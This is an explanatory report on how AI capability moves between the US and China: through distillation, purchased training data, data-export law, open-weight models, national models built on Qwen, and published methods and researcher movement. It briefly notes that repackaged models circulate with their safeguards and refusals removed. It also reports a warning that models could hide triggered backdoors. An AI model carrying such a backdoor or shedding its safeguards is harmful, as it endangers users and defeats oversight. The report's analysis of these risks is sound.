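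Someone who only downloads a file from Tsinghua may never have agreed to OpenAI's ban on competing uses, and blocking accounts doesn't stop people from downloading a file that is already public.

Published datasets are a limited substitute for access to the model that generated their answers. The answers are only as recent as the date they were collected, and a developer can't request more on subjects where their own model is weak. The countries these source models come from have also changed. The answers in the American-led OpenThoughts dataset, for instance, come from a Chinese model.

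### Data made to order

The web has few complete records of how people do office work. Developers who want a model to learn to value a company or resolve support requests therefore pay vendors for reinforcement-learning environments where it can practice. Each environment consists of an imitation of the software an employee would use, a set of tasks, and a way to score the results.

*America Must Protect Its Training Data* (Dagher, 2026) describes how much work it takes to build simulated workplaces for AI. For one set of tests, the American vendor Mercor assembled 256 professionals with nearly 13 years' experience on average. Each spent five to ten days building simulated firms. A good copy of a workplace chat program costs around $300,000. Vendors can sell the same environment to several customers, and a developer who wants exclusive use pays four to five times as much.

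Those resales matter because vendors know a lot about their customers. The American advocacy group ARI (2025) warns that annotation companies, which label and write training examples, can learn which abilities a developer is trying to improve. A Chinese company that buys a non-exclusive environment may therefore benefit from the judgement of the American lab that first requested it.

Forbes reported in 2026 that the six largest Chinese developers spend about $500 million a year with American data companies. According to the newsletter Roko's Basilisk, the figure comes from two data-labelling entrepreneurs, who relied on estimates by executives at Tencent and ByteDance. It covers a broad category of services, and EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026) notes that there is no separate estimate for environments. Mercor alone took in $614 million in the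 first half of 2026, about 91% of it from model developers, as 茄子 reported in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (2026). If the Forbes figure is right, the six Chinese developers together spend about 40% of what Mercor would earn in a year at that rate.

| Vendor | Reported dealings with China | Who says so |
|---|---|---|
| Surge AI (US) | Sells environments to Moonshot and Z.ai | SemiAnalysis, as its analysts' belief |
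| Mercor (US) | Sells training data to Chinese customers | Founders of two rivals, Scale AI and Micro1 |
| Appen (Australia) | Labels data for Chinese developers | The Information |
| Scale AI (US) | Refuses to sell to Chinese labs | Scale AI |
| Sapien (US) | Uses labellers in China | ARI |

The claim about Surge comes from *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026), a report by the research firm SemiAnalysis. Kourabi and Patel also believe the environments "played a huge part" in improving Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking and Z.ai's GLM-4.6. *The Data Labeling Company Serving Chinese Model Builders*, by Palazzolo, covers Appen.

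Mercor's chief executive denies helping anyone copy OpenAI's or Anthropic's models, according to Куликова in *Миллиардеры ИИ-рынка поссорились из-за Mercor*. That denial doesn't cover sales to China. The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* cites two unnamed people who say Mercor plans an Asian office partly to win Chinese developers as customers. *Training Data Is a National Security Asset* (Fenkell, 2026) says Scale has turned down revenue to keep to its policy, and calls for other vendors that serve the US military to meet the same standard. Scale has a commercial interest in the argument too, because its rivals would lose customers that Scale doesn't have.

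China may be a small part of some vendors' business. Global Times' *Forcing businesses to cut ties with China shows US anxiety* (2026) cites a New York Post report that four major vendors still work with Chinese labs, and that one of them earned only about 2% of its second-quarter revenue in China. The Chinese newspaper interprets the pressure on such companies as a sign of American anxiety. Representative Michael McCaul has warned the vendors to stop working with Chinese labs if they want government contracts. In November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the Select Committee on China concluded in a joint report that "American firms are helping supply the data that trains PRC models".

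Visitors to Chinese labs gave a somewhat different account. According to the notes on Lambert's visits by bayesiansapien (2026), the labs mostly build their own reinforcement-learning data because what Chinese vendors offer is poor. Interconnected reports that one team tried local vendors and found it a waste of time. These accounts are consistent with large purchases from America, since a lab that can't buy good data at home can make it or import it. But they are evidence against the idea that Chinese reinforcement learning depends mainly on American environments.

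Interconnected also concludes that independent labs such as DeepSeek and Moonshot distil because they lack data, while labs inside Alibaba, Xiaomi or ByteDance can use data their parent companies collect. The claim about independent labs is plausible, but the claim about the others looks weaker now that Anthropic has accused Alibaba of distilling far more than anyone else, and Xiaomi of distilling some.

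A Chinese industry is forming to collect training data from professionals. Alibaba's Siriser and ByteDance's Xpert pay teachers, engineers and others 100 to 500 yuan (about $15 to $74) per task to show how they do their jobs, according to Novaknown's *China’s Professionals Are Moonlighting for Their Replacements* (2026). The government is encouraging this. A draft policy that CSET translated as *Initiative to Promote the Construction of High-Quality Industrial Datasets* (2026) treats data as a growing bottleneck, especially for robots and other systems that act in the physical world.

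### What American and Chinese law restricts

Both governments limit exports of data, but they wrote their main rules to protect personal and sensitive information.

| | US Justice Department rule | China's rules on data leaving the country |
|---|---|---|
| In force | April 2025 | Several laws since 2017, current thresholds since March 2024 |
| Data covered | Americans' genetic, biometric, location, health and financial data, and linked personal identifiers; some data about government sites and staff | Personal information, and "important data" whose misuse could harm national security, the economy or public health |
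| Amount | Over 100 people for genomes, rising to over 100,000 for identifiers; no minimum for government-related data | Security review from one million people, or 10,000 if the information is sensitive; no minimum for important data |
| Effect | Bans sales to China, Russia and four other countries; sets security conditions for some other dealings | Requires a government review, or a standard contract or certification for smaller transfers |

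Section 202.249 of the American rule excludes data that "does not relate to an individual", even if it is a trade secret. Training data such as a worked solution to a physics problem or a simulated accounting firm with invented employees is therefore exempt. The section also excludes data that is lawfully available to everyone through open repositories, so most web text is exempt even when it names people. The rule would still cover a vendor selling large numbers of real patients' records, whatever the buyer wanted them for.

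Chinese law leaves a similar gap. Web pages, code and mathematics problems rarely count as important data, and a company can generally assume that its data doesn't qualify unless the authorities have said it does. This makes it easier for Chinese developers to train abroad. The Irish Times' *China’s tech giants take AI model training offshore to tap Nvidia chips* (2025) reports that Alibaba and ByteDance use data centres in South-East Asia. Futurism's *Manchurian Moves*, citing the Wall Street Journal, describes Chinese engineers flying to Malaysia with suitcases of hard drives, each holding terabytes of training data.

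Beijing may control some exports of training data before Washington does. In July 2026, Chinese officials discussed adding training data to the country's list of controlled technologies, according to TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology*. The draft that the commerce ministry published on 16 October covers 23 AI technologies, including some for models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the controls would not cover anything already public through open-source releases or academic papers.

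Dagher wants the United States to extend the Justice Department's rule to made-to-order data. Under his proposal, vendors could not sell to listed Chinese developers, and would have to find out who owns any other customer and what the data is for. He thinks this would be easier to enforce than limits on access to models, because a vendor has a handful of well-known customers while an AI company has millions. The proposal exempts datasets open to the public, partly because the emergency-powers law behind the rule doesn't let the president restrict "informational materials".

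The disagreement is mainly about how quickly China could replace what it buys. Dagher says a few American companies hold the know-how, which took years to build. Interconnected calls data a low-margin business that is easy to enter, and expects Chinese suppliers to appear if there is demand. Siriser and Xpert are some evidence for Interconnected's view, though nobody has published a comparison of their data with Surge's or Mercor's.

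### Language and values

Training text also reflects the habits of the people who wrote it. English dominates the web. *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips* (Stan, 2026) puts Chinese at only 1.3% of web content, although it accounts for around 5% of the pages in Common Crawl. Developers working in other languages often fill the gap by translating English text. The team behind Jais, an Arabic model from Abu Dhabi, used machine translation from English to produce about a quarter of its Arabic text.

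*Do Llamas Work in English?* (Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues, 2024) looked for the effects of mostly English training data inside Meta's Llama 2 models. The researchers gave the models simple tasks in other languages, such as translating a French word into Chinese, and checked which word scored highest at each layer of the network. In the middle layers, the English word for the right answer often scored higher than the Chinese one, which overtook it only near the final layer.

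The values a model expresses can lean the same way. *Cultural bias and cultural alignment of large language models* (Tao, Viberg and colleagues, 2024) compared five OpenAI models' answers to questions from an international values survey with those of people in 107 countries and territories. By default, the models' answers were closest to those of people in English-speaking and Protestant European countries. Telling the newer models to answer as someone from a particular country brought their answers closer to that country's in 71% to 81% of cases. These results don't separate the effect of web text from that of OpenAI's later training on how the models should behave.

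An experiment with Chinese state media comes closer to isolating the effect of training text. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Propaganda is Already Influencing Large Language Models*, found large amounts of state-coordinated material in public Chinese-language training data. When they trained an open-weight model further on such material, it answered questions about China's leaders and institutions more favourably. Commercial models also gave more favourable answers to these questions in Chinese than in English. An American or European company that trains on Chinese web pages to improve its model's Chinese can therefore import some of the Chinese government's messaging.

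## Open-weight models and the countries that build on them

A company that downloads a model's weights can build on somebody else's pre-training. Until 2024, most developers who did this started from models made by Meta or the French company Mistral, but by 2026 most started from Alibaba's.

### What a developer can do with weights

To run a model, a developer needs its weights and a small file describing the network's layout, plus enough chip memory to hold everything. Thinking Machines, an American company founded by former OpenAI staff, released an open-weight model called Inkling in July 2026 and published commands for running it with several free programs. Inkling's 975 billion weights take up 1.95 terabytes at two bytes each, slightly more than 24 of Nvidia's H100 chips can hold.

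Compression makes running a model cheaper. The usual method, quantisation, stores each weight in fewer bits. In a simple version, a group of weights shares a scale *s*, and each weight *w* becomes a whole number *q* chosen so that *s* × *q* is close to *w*. With a scale of 0.1, the weights 0.21, −0.70 and 0.42 become 2, −7 and 4, which the chip multiplies by the scale to get 0.2, −0.7 and 0.4. Any whole number from −8 to 7 fits in four bits, so the file shrinks to about a quarter of its size, but the model loses some accuracy.

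The saving matters most for the biggest models. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, which made it by far the largest open-weight model at its release in July 2026, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026). At two bytes per weight, it would need 5.6 terabytes of memory, more than the imaginary company's 64 chips could hold if they were H100s. At four bits per weight, it would fit on about 20 H100s.

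Fine-tuning changes how the model behaves. A developer with modest hardware can use LoRA. The small addition it trains is the product of two thin tables, *B* and *A*, so a table of original weights *W* becomes

*W*′ = *W* + *BA*

If *W* has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains 16.8 million numbers. If *B* has 16 columns and *A* has 16 rows, the developer trains 131,000 numbers, less than 1% as many.

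Developers can also merge models without training anything. Suppose two teams fine-tune the same base model *W*₀, one on Japanese and one on mathematics, producing *W*₁ and *W*₂. A merged model is

*W*₀ + *a*(*W*₁ − *W*₀) + *b*(*W*₂ − *W*₀)

where *a* and *b* set how much of each change to keep. If a weight starts at 0.50 and ends at 0.56 in the Japanese model and 0.47 in the mathematics model, the merged weight is 0.53 when *a* and *b* are both 1. This normally works only for models with a common ancestor, because otherwise the same position in the two files does different jobs. In 2024 the Tokyo company Sakana AI made a Japanese mathematics model by merging one Japanese model and two English mathematics models, all descended from Mistral 7B.

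Continued pre-training is more expensive and can change a model much more. Moonshot made *Kimi K2.5* (2026) by training its own Kimi K2 on about 15 trillion more tokens of text and images, almost as many as K2 was originally trained on. Developers can also reuse a model's weights to build a model of a different size. In 2023 the South Korean company Upstage made SOLAR from two copies of Mistral 7B's 32 layers. It removed the last eight layers from one copy and the first eight from the other, joined them into a 48-layer model, and trained that model further.

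A developer can also use the downloaded model as a teacher for on-policy distillation, which needs the teacher's token probabilities. This is simplest if the teacher and student divide text into the same tokens, since otherwise their probabilities can't be compared directly.

Open-weight models have come with less and less information about their training data. In *Economies of Open Intelligence*, Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) examined downloads from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. Models whose developers disclosed the available training data fell from 79.3% of downloads in 2022 to 39% in 2025.

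### Copies and licences

A developer can't recall weights once others have them. Someone unconnected with Thinking Machines has already copied its *Inkling* model to a separate Hugging Face page under the same permissive Apache 2.0 licence. Altered models also spread this way. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) describes accounts that repackage versions with their safeguards removed. Of these versions, 57% derive from Western models and 38% from Chinese ones.

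Licences still influence companies that have customers and reputations to protect. Kimi K3's licence requires any business that sells access to models and makes over $20 million a year to negotiate a separate agreement with Moonshot before offering K3, according to *Korea’s Trillion-Dollar Sovereign AI Investment* (Kan, Wang and Patel, 2026). A large American cloud company would probably comply, because its use of K3 would be public and Moonshot could sue.

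Moonshot would struggle even to learn that a company was running K3 privately. A licence is weaker still against an anonymous user, or one whose government has no interest in enforcing it. Meta's licence forbade military use, yet researchers linked to China's military built on Llama. Courts haven't settled how far copyright protects weights.

### From Llama to Qwen

Meta gave the first Llama weights only to approved researchers in February 2023, but someone posted them online within about a week. Llama 2 followed in July with a licence that allowed most commercial use. Developers in many countries began adapting both. One Chinese team added 20,000 Chinese tokens to Llama's vocabulary and continued pre-training the model on Chinese text.

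Other developers borrowed Llama's design and did their own training. In November 2023 the Chinese start-up 01.AI, founded by the investor Kai-Fu Lee, released Yi-34B. An outside developer noticed that it had Llama's structure, with two groups of weights renamed. 01.AI agreed to restore the names but said it had trained the weights from scratch. If so, copying the published design saved it some experiments but not the cost of pre-training. DeepSeek's first general language model also largely followed Llama's design.

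*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 of the main open language models on Hugging Face. In January 2024, 58% of new derivatives (fine-tuned versions and other adaptations) were based on European models, almost all from Mistral. Meta's share peaked at 44% in August 2024. Qwen's share rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026, when Meta's was 11%.

In December 2024, DeepSeek's V3 moved China ahead of the United States among open models on Arena, a site that ranks models by having people compare answers without knowing which model wrote them. Chinese models overtook American ones in total downloads in late July 2025. By March 2026, Chinese models had 1.15 billion downloads, compared with 723 million for American models and 163 million for European ones. Qwen alone had 942 million, about twice as many as Llama.

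Chinese models also lead in other counts, though the margin varies. Hugging Face (2026) published its own figures, and *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026) examined which models researchers choose for their papers.

| Source | What it counts | Chinese share | American share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longpre and colleagues | Downloads from August 2024 to August 2025 of all kinds of model created in that period | 17.1% | 15.8% |
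| Lambert and Brand | Downloads of main language models, November 2023 to March 2026 | 56% | 36% |
| Hugging Face | Downloads over roughly a year, to early 2026 | 41% | Not given |
| *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* | Open-weight choices in papers that use a single model family | 60.5% | Not given |

Longpre's shares are low partly because the team included image generators and other models, and partly because of how it assigned credit. Individuals and international groups account for more than half of the downloads in the first row. The most downloaded account, with 16.4%, belongs to a community that repackages other developers' models. Downloads of its compressed copies of Qwen models don't count toward Alibaba's share.

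Downloads are also a poor measure of use. Automated software tests download the same small model repeatedly, while a company that serves a large model to a million customers may count as one download. Longpre's team reduced the effect of repeated downloads by counting at most one per user per day. Lambert and Brand found that models with fewer than ten billion weights account for about three-quarters of downloads. Six small Qwen3 models had as many downloads in February 2026 as everything from OpenAI, Nvidia, Mistral, Moonshot, MiniMax and Zhipu combined.

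American models did much better when Lambert and Brand compared models only with others of similar size. OpenAI's larger gpt-oss model and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super had 17 to 20 times the downloads expected for their size, while DeepSeek V3.2 and GLM-4.7 had fewer than expected. Qwen's huge lead therefore comes largely from its small models, which suit students and researchers and run on ordinary computers.

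Alibaba's own figures are larger. It told Fortune (2026) that Qwen had passed 3 billion downloads in six months and had more than 300,000 derivatives. Hugging Face counted 151,448 derivatives, according to an August 2026 report quoted by Constellation Research. Alibaba may be counting other sites as well. Even by Hugging Face's count, Qwen had 2.6 times as many derivatives as all of Meta's models.

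### National models with foreign foundations

Governments that want a model for their own language can, like companies, train one from scratch or build on an open-weight model. Singapore's SEA-LION project trained its first model from scratch in 2023 and built later versions on Llama, Google's Gemma and, from November 2025, Qwen. Japan's Swallow project expanded Llama 2's vocabulary and trained the model further on Japanese. In the United Arab Emirates, one institute trained Falcon from scratch, and a university in Abu Dhabi and the company G42 later built the reasoning model K2 Think on Qwen2.5.

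Much of the reason countries build on open-weight models is that it saves money. The Indian project that continued an existing model's pre-training used about 53,000 chip-hours, which would cost about $106,000 at $2 an hour. Kan and colleagues estimate that the South Korean start-up Motif spent about $15 million on computing for Motif 3, which it trained from scratch. This comparison overstates the saving, because Motif's figure includes experiments and the Indian one doesn't. Kan and colleagues point out that any major country could afford $15 million.

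South Korea decided to fund models trained from scratch. In August 2025 the science ministry selected five teams, led by Naver Cloud, LG AI Research, SK Telecom, NC AI and Upstage, to compete to build national models. It praised them for pursuing "the essence of sovereign AI", according to The Korea Times' *5 consortia selected to carry out Korea's national AI foundation model project* (2025). The government spent about $45 million on data and rented about 3,000 H100-equivalent chips for teams that lacked their own. It planned to eliminate one team roughly every six months until two remained.

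In January 2026 NC AI came last and was eliminated as planned, but the ministry also disqualified Naver. Naver's model used Qwen's encoders with their weights unchanged. These encoders are separate networks that convert images and sound into numbers the language model can process. According to Inven Global's *LG AI Tops Korea's Sovereign AI Project*, the ministry explained that teams could use open designs but had to train the weights themselves instead of "free-riding on someone else's training experience".

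Naver replied that the encoders were a small part of the system and that it had its own to replace them. Kan and colleagues say that the ministry had not made clear beforehand what teams could borrow, while the ministry says that Naver never asked. The ministry's answers were still ambiguous afterwards. It said that a team must initialise its weights and then train them, which seems to rule out starting from Qwen at all. But it also said that the problem was leaving the borrowed weights frozen, and by that standard a team might pass after training Qwen's encoder a little further. The ministry promised more specific rules, and scores that would depend on how much training a team did itself.

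Whether Naver deserved to be dropped depends on what the country wanted from the project. If it wanted a model that no foreign company could switch off, the Qwen encoders did little harm, because Alibaba can't take back downloaded weights. But if it wanted teams that know how to train every part of a model, Naver had skipped some of that work. The ministry's wording fits the second aim better.

Critics also faulted Upstage and SK Telecom for how they credited other people's work, but the ministry's experts treated this as an ethical lapse and let both continue. Motif, which had fewer than 30 staff and 768 Nvidia B200 chips, took Naver's place. Motif 3 scored highest of the four remaining models on benchmarks, and above the best American open models on one independent index. The ministry still eliminated it in August because it came last with both expert reviewers and test users. Kan and colleagues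 call the result baffling and criticise the scoring as opaque.

LG, SK Telecom and Upstage advanced in the contest. Money Today (2026) reported that, at the same time, the ministry was considering a major restructuring of the contest because Korean models lagged far behind the world's best in performance.

### Chinese weights in American products

American companies also use the same models. Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, said in October 2025 that its customer-service agent relied heavily on Qwen, which he called fast and cheap. In March 2026 a user of the American coding tool Cursor noticed a Kimi identifier in its traffic. Cursor then confirmed that it had built its Composer 2 model on Kimi K2.5, and said that only about a quarter of the computing used to make the final model had gone into the base model.

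Inkling is a different case because Thinking Machines did its own pre-training. According to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026), the company used data generated by open models, including Kimi K2.5, in the final phase of training. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about model design, says that the data was used for supervised fine-tuning and that most of the later computing went into reinforcement learning. The company's model card mentions "synthetically generated" data without naming the models that produced it, and its *Training Data Documentation* says only that the company generates and uses such data.

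The finished Inkling roughly matched its teacher, Kimi K2.5, on several tests and beat it on others. In the results Thinking Machines published, Inkling scored 87.2% on GPQA Diamond, compared with 87.9% for Kimi K2.5. On Terminal-Bench, which tests work at a computer's command line, Inkling scored 63.8, compared with 51.3 for Kimi K2.5. Kimi's text therefore gave Inkling a starting point for reinforcement learning but did not limit it to Kimi's level of performance.

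Inkling would probably count as home-grown under South Korea's rule about weights, even though it learned from a Chinese model's text. Some of what it learned may also have come from the United States. Anthropic says that Moonshot had collected millions of Claude exchanges by February 2026, though no one has shown that they influenced Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, let alone Inkling. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* points to an odd result of the current rules, which let an American start-up train on Kimi's answers but not on Claude's or ChatGPT's. Sequoia, which invests in such start-ups, wants American frontier labs to sell them limited training rights.

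### The argument over open release

The Trump administration considered banning Chinese open-weight models in July 2026, soon after Kimi K3 came out. In response, more than 200 companies and organisations signed a letter, published as Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The signatories, who included Nvidia, Google, Meta and OpenAI, argued that open weights let universities and small firms build on advanced models without training their own, keep customers from being locked in to one supplier, and let outsiders find faults.

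Most of the letter's signatories had something to gain from Chinese models staying available. Forlini (2026) notes in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* that Nvidia sells the chips needed to run the models, and that companies such as Replit, a coding platform, get cheaper models to build products on. Replit's president, Michele Catasta, said he hoped Chinese models would push prices down. Anthropic, which did not sign, also has an interest because it sells closed models. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, opposed a ban and agreed with the letter about access, competition and customers' control, but not about safety.

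The signatories' claim about outside scrutiny has support. Anyone can test an open-weight model without the developer's permission, and Rawat and colleagues' statistical test for distillation depends on probabilities that closed providers usually withhold. But outsiders who have the weights still can't see the training data or rule out hidden behaviour. Sequoia warns that a model could contain a backdoor that stays dormant until a particular trigger activates it, though it does not allege that any Chinese model has one.

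Open release can also give a country influence over technical standards. If half the researchers who choose an open model choose Qwen, they will write tools and tests that work well with it, which gives other developers another reason to use it. But developers can leave quickly. Meta's share of new derivatives fell from 44% to 11% in 18 months, despite the software written for Llama.

One argument against releasing a model's weights is that rival labs abroad can build on the model or train their own models on its outputs. This argument is strong when the model is better than anything else available, but much weaker for an American open model that trails Kimi or GLM, because Chinese labs already have better domestic models.

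Safety is harder to settle. Users can fine-tune a model to remove its refusals, and the developer can't monitor how they use it. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that Zhipu's GLM-5.3 could turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update. The letter's signatories reply that defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. Amodei thinks attackers could just as easily have the advantage, especially in biology, where designing a pathogen may take much less time than developing and distributing a vaccine.

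He wants mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, and says the system would need China's participation to work. Thinking Machines ran tests of this kind on Inkling, including on versions with their refusals suppressed, and concluded that it added no significant risk beyond that of existing open models. Comparing a model with existing ones is a reasonable standard for one release, but if every developer uses it, each slightly more dangerous model raises the baseline for the next, and the total risk can grow without any model failing the test.

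Amodei also argues that banning American companies from using Chinese models would do little for safety, because legitimate American businesses are unlikely to use them for crime. The ban would mostly protect companies like his from cheap competition.

### Whether Chinese developers will keep publishing

Chinese companies became more open with their models during 2025. Hugging Face's *One Year Since the “DeepSeek Moment”* reports that Baidu and Moonshot moved from mostly closed models to open releases. The record since then is mixed. Epoch AI lists Alibaba's Qwen3-Max and Qwen 3.6 Plus as available only through an API, although Alibaba still publishes many smaller models. Moonshot released the weights of its largest model, K3, but with a new limit on commercial use.

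Alibaba withheld the weights of Qwen 3.6 Plus, but by spring 2026 the model scored no higher than the open-weight Kimi K2.6 on Epoch AI's capability index. Qwen scored 149.1 and Kimi 151.6, a difference well within the margin of error. Meta, whose Llama models had started much of the move to open weights, released Muse Spark that April only through an API.

The Chinese government could also restrict releases. Sequoia cites a Reuters report that officials have discussed limiting foreign access to advanced models, including some not yet released. The draft export controls of October 2026 would not cover technology that is already public. A country that had built its national model on Qwen could therefore keep using the version it had downloaded, but it would have to find or train another base model to keep up.

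## Published methods, people and stolen secrets

A developer can learn how a foreign company built its model without having the model's weights or outputs. Sometimes the company publishes its method. If it keeps the method secret, the finished model still shows rivals that what it does is possible, and its behaviour may hint at how it works. Researchers also gossip with friends at other companies, and some change jobs. Epoch AI calls what a company gains from rivals' research "spillovers", and suggests that AI may have a "four minute mile" effect, in which one lab's breakthrough persuades others that a problem is worth their effort.

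Reasoning models are the clearest case. OpenAI released the first one and kept its method secret, and four months later a Chinese company published a working method.

### What OpenAI disclosed about o1

OpenAI released an early version of o1 on 12 September 2024. *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) says that OpenAI used large-scale reinforcement learning to teach the model to use its chain of thought productively, and that results kept improving with more of this training and more time to think before answering. The model ranked in the 89th percentile on competitive programming questions. OpenAI published a few examples of the model's full chain of thought but showed customers only a summary.

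The announcement left out the training algorithm, the tasks and how OpenAI scored the model's attempts. Rivals knew that reinforcement learning on long chains of thought was worth a lot of money, but had to guess the rest. Many guessed that the model searched through partial solutions, as a chess program searches through moves. *Scaling of Search and Learning*, a December 2024 roadmap for reproducing o1, listed search as one of four main components.

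When DeepSeek trained R1, released in January 2025, it scored only the final answer and the format for mathematics and code. R1 needed no such search, and DeepSeek did not train a second model to grade each step of the reasoning.

### How DeepSeek trained R1

DeepSeek's algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), was older than o1. The company had published it in February 2024, in its paper on mathematical models. Each round of training has four steps:

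1. The model answers the same question several times. DeepSeek used 16 attempts.
2. A program scores each attempt. It compares a mathematical answer with the known one, or runs code against tests, and checks that the working is inside the required tags.
3. The algorithm compares each score *r*ᵢ with the rest of the group: *A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean) / standard deviation.
4. Training makes attempts with a positive *A* more likely and the others less likely. It limits how far the model can move in one update, and penalises it for drifting from an earlier version of itself.

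If four of the 16 attempts are right and score 1, and the other 12 score 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right attempt gets +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If all 16 are right or all 16 are wrong, the model learns nothing from the question, so the developer needs questions the model can sometimes solve.

The usual algorithm at the time, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), trains a second network to predict the final score from each point in an unfinished answer. *DeepSeek-R1* explains that this network is typically about as large as the model itself, and that its task is very hard when answers are scored only at the end. GRPO uses the group's average score instead, which saves memory and computing.

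DeepSeek first applied GRPO to its V3 base model without supervised fine-tuning. The model made about 5.3 million attempts over 10,400 updates, each with 32 questions. Its score on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. It also began to write longer answers and check its own work, although DeepSeek had given it no examples of this.

The resulting model, R1-Zero, handled ordinary requests badly, and its reasoning was hard to read and mixed English and Chinese. DeepSeek needed four more stages to fix these problems. In the table, IF-Eval tests whether a model follows instructions, and AlpacaEval compares its answers to general requests with another model's.

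| Version | Latest training stage | AIME 2024 | IF-Eval | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | Reinforcement learning only | 77.9 | 46.6 | 24.7 |
| Dev1 | Fine-tuning on thousands of readable examples | 59.0 | 71.7 | 50.1 |
| Dev2 | Reinforcement learning, with a reward for keeping to one language | 74.0 | 72.0 | 55.8 |
| Dev3 | Fine-tuning on reasoning and general examples | 78.1 | 78.1 | 62.1 |
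| R1 | Reinforcement learning on reasoning and general requests | 79.8 | 83.3 | 87.6 |

The readable examples made the model much better at following instructions but lowered its AIME score by 19 points. The next stage recovered most of the loss. A rival who read the paper could plan for that. DeepSeek also listed problems it had not solved. Software engineering tasks took so long to score that it had done little reinforcement learning on them, and it had no reliable way to score writing automatically.

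### How fast others followed

Several labs had reasoning models before DeepSeek published its method. DeepSeek and Alibaba released previews in November 2024, and Google released one in December. Moonshot announced Kimi k1.5 the same day DeepSeek released R1. Anthropic's first public reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, came out in February 2025, but Epoch AI has heard by word of mouth that Anthropic reproduced o1's method within about two weeks of its announcement.

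Those dates make the copying look faster than it was. OpenAI had probably finished o1 some time before announcing it, and other labs may already have been working on similar ideas. R1 also involved some transfer of data, not only of an idea. DeepSeek says it did not deliberately add OpenAI's outputs to V3's pre-training, but acknowledges that some of the web pages it used contained many answers written by OpenAI's models.

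The reproduction of AlphaFold 2 is a clearer example in that respect. AlphaFold 2, a Google DeepMind system that predicts a protein's shape from its amino acid sequence, won the blind prediction contest CASP14 in late 2020. DeepMind had only outlined the design, so outsiders knew roughly which kinds of network it used but not the exact architecture, loss function or training tricks. Within about seven months, a small academic team had built RoseTTAFold, which came close to AlphaFold 2's accuracy.

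On the contest's proteins, RoseTTAFold scored 80.3% and AlphaFold 2 scored 90.2% on a measure of how well the predicted shape matches the real one. Epoch AI, which read these scores off a chart, estimates that the academics used about half as much computing as DeepMind, running 64 chips for four weeks. Some of the ten-point gap may come from this difference in computing, and some from details of AlphaFold 2 that the academics had not guessed. DeepMind published those details the same day the RoseTTAFold paper came out, so nobody learned how long the academics would have needed to work them out.

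### Methods that came from China

DeepSeek's papers have been useful to developers abroad. Multi-head latent attention (MLA), which DeepSeek published in May 2024, reduces the memory a model needs while generating text. To choose the next token, each layer of a model uses stored "keys", which help determine how relevant each earlier token is, and "values", which hold the information to pass on. In a long conversation, these keys and values can take up more memory than a single chip has.

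With MLA, each layer stores one short list of numbers per token and reconstructs the keys and values from it when needed. DeepSeek-V3 has 128 sets of keys and values per layer, and each key and each value has 128 numbers. The ordinary method would therefore store 32,768 numbers per token in each layer, while MLA stores 576. Across V3's 61 layers, at two bytes per number, a conversation of 100,000 tokens takes about 7 gigabytes with MLA instead of 400. Most developers were already saving memory by storing fewer sets of keys and values and sharing them within each layer. With eight shared sets, the same conversation would take about 25 gigabytes, roughly 3.5 times as much as with MLA.

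The French company Mistral adopted nearly the whole V3 design, including MLA, for Mistral Large 3 in December 2025. GRPO spread further because a developer can use it on an existing model without changing its architecture. Mistral used a modified version to train Magistral, its first reasoning model, in June 2025. The American Olmo 3 team also built its reinforcement learning on GRPO.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish too little for outsiders to tell whether they use either method, but all three can read the papers. In this respect the closed American labs have the advantage, because they can study DeepSeek's methods in detail while DeepSeek has to infer theirs.

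### Where researchers train and work

Papers often leave out failed experiments and the judgement that comes from running them. People take that knowledge with them when they move, so several studies have tracked where AI researchers trained and where they work now.

In *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI’s Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (April 2025), Johnston and Zegart traced the careers of 201 of the 223 researchers who wrote DeepSeek's first five papers. Only 49, or 24%, had ever held a research position in the United States, and 63% of those had spent just one year there. Their June 2026 update for the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford University, added two newer papers. Of the 271 researchers with known affiliations, 145 had spent their whole recorded careers at Chinese institutions. Another 80, or 30%, had worked or studied in the United States at some point.

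These figures are good evidence that a company can build a frontier model with staff who mostly trained in China, but much weaker evidence for the update's other claim, that America trains researchers who then leave. The update reports that 70.3% of the authors who had moved between countries ended up in China. But everyone in the sample had worked on a paper for a Chinese company, so most people who moved from China to America and stayed would not appear in it.

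*Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) tracked 100 researchers who had first degrees from China, worked at American institutions in 2019 and had papers at that year's NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. By late 2025, 87 were still at American institutions, ten had gone to China and three were elsewhere. One of the ten was Yang Zhilin, who earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University and founded Moonshot in 2023. Of the other nine, one had also founded a company, and two had taken leading roles at large technology companies. A few departures can therefore matter a good deal, although Yang's best-known work in America was already public.

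The same researchers see signs that fewer Chinese graduates now come to America. Their figures come from the Paulson Institute's surveys of NeurIPS authors. The last figure for 2022 is from KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*, which cites the same institute.

| Share of top researchers | 2019 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| First degree from China | 29% | Nearly half |
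| Working at Chinese institutions | 11% | 28% |
| Working at US institutions | 59% | 42% |
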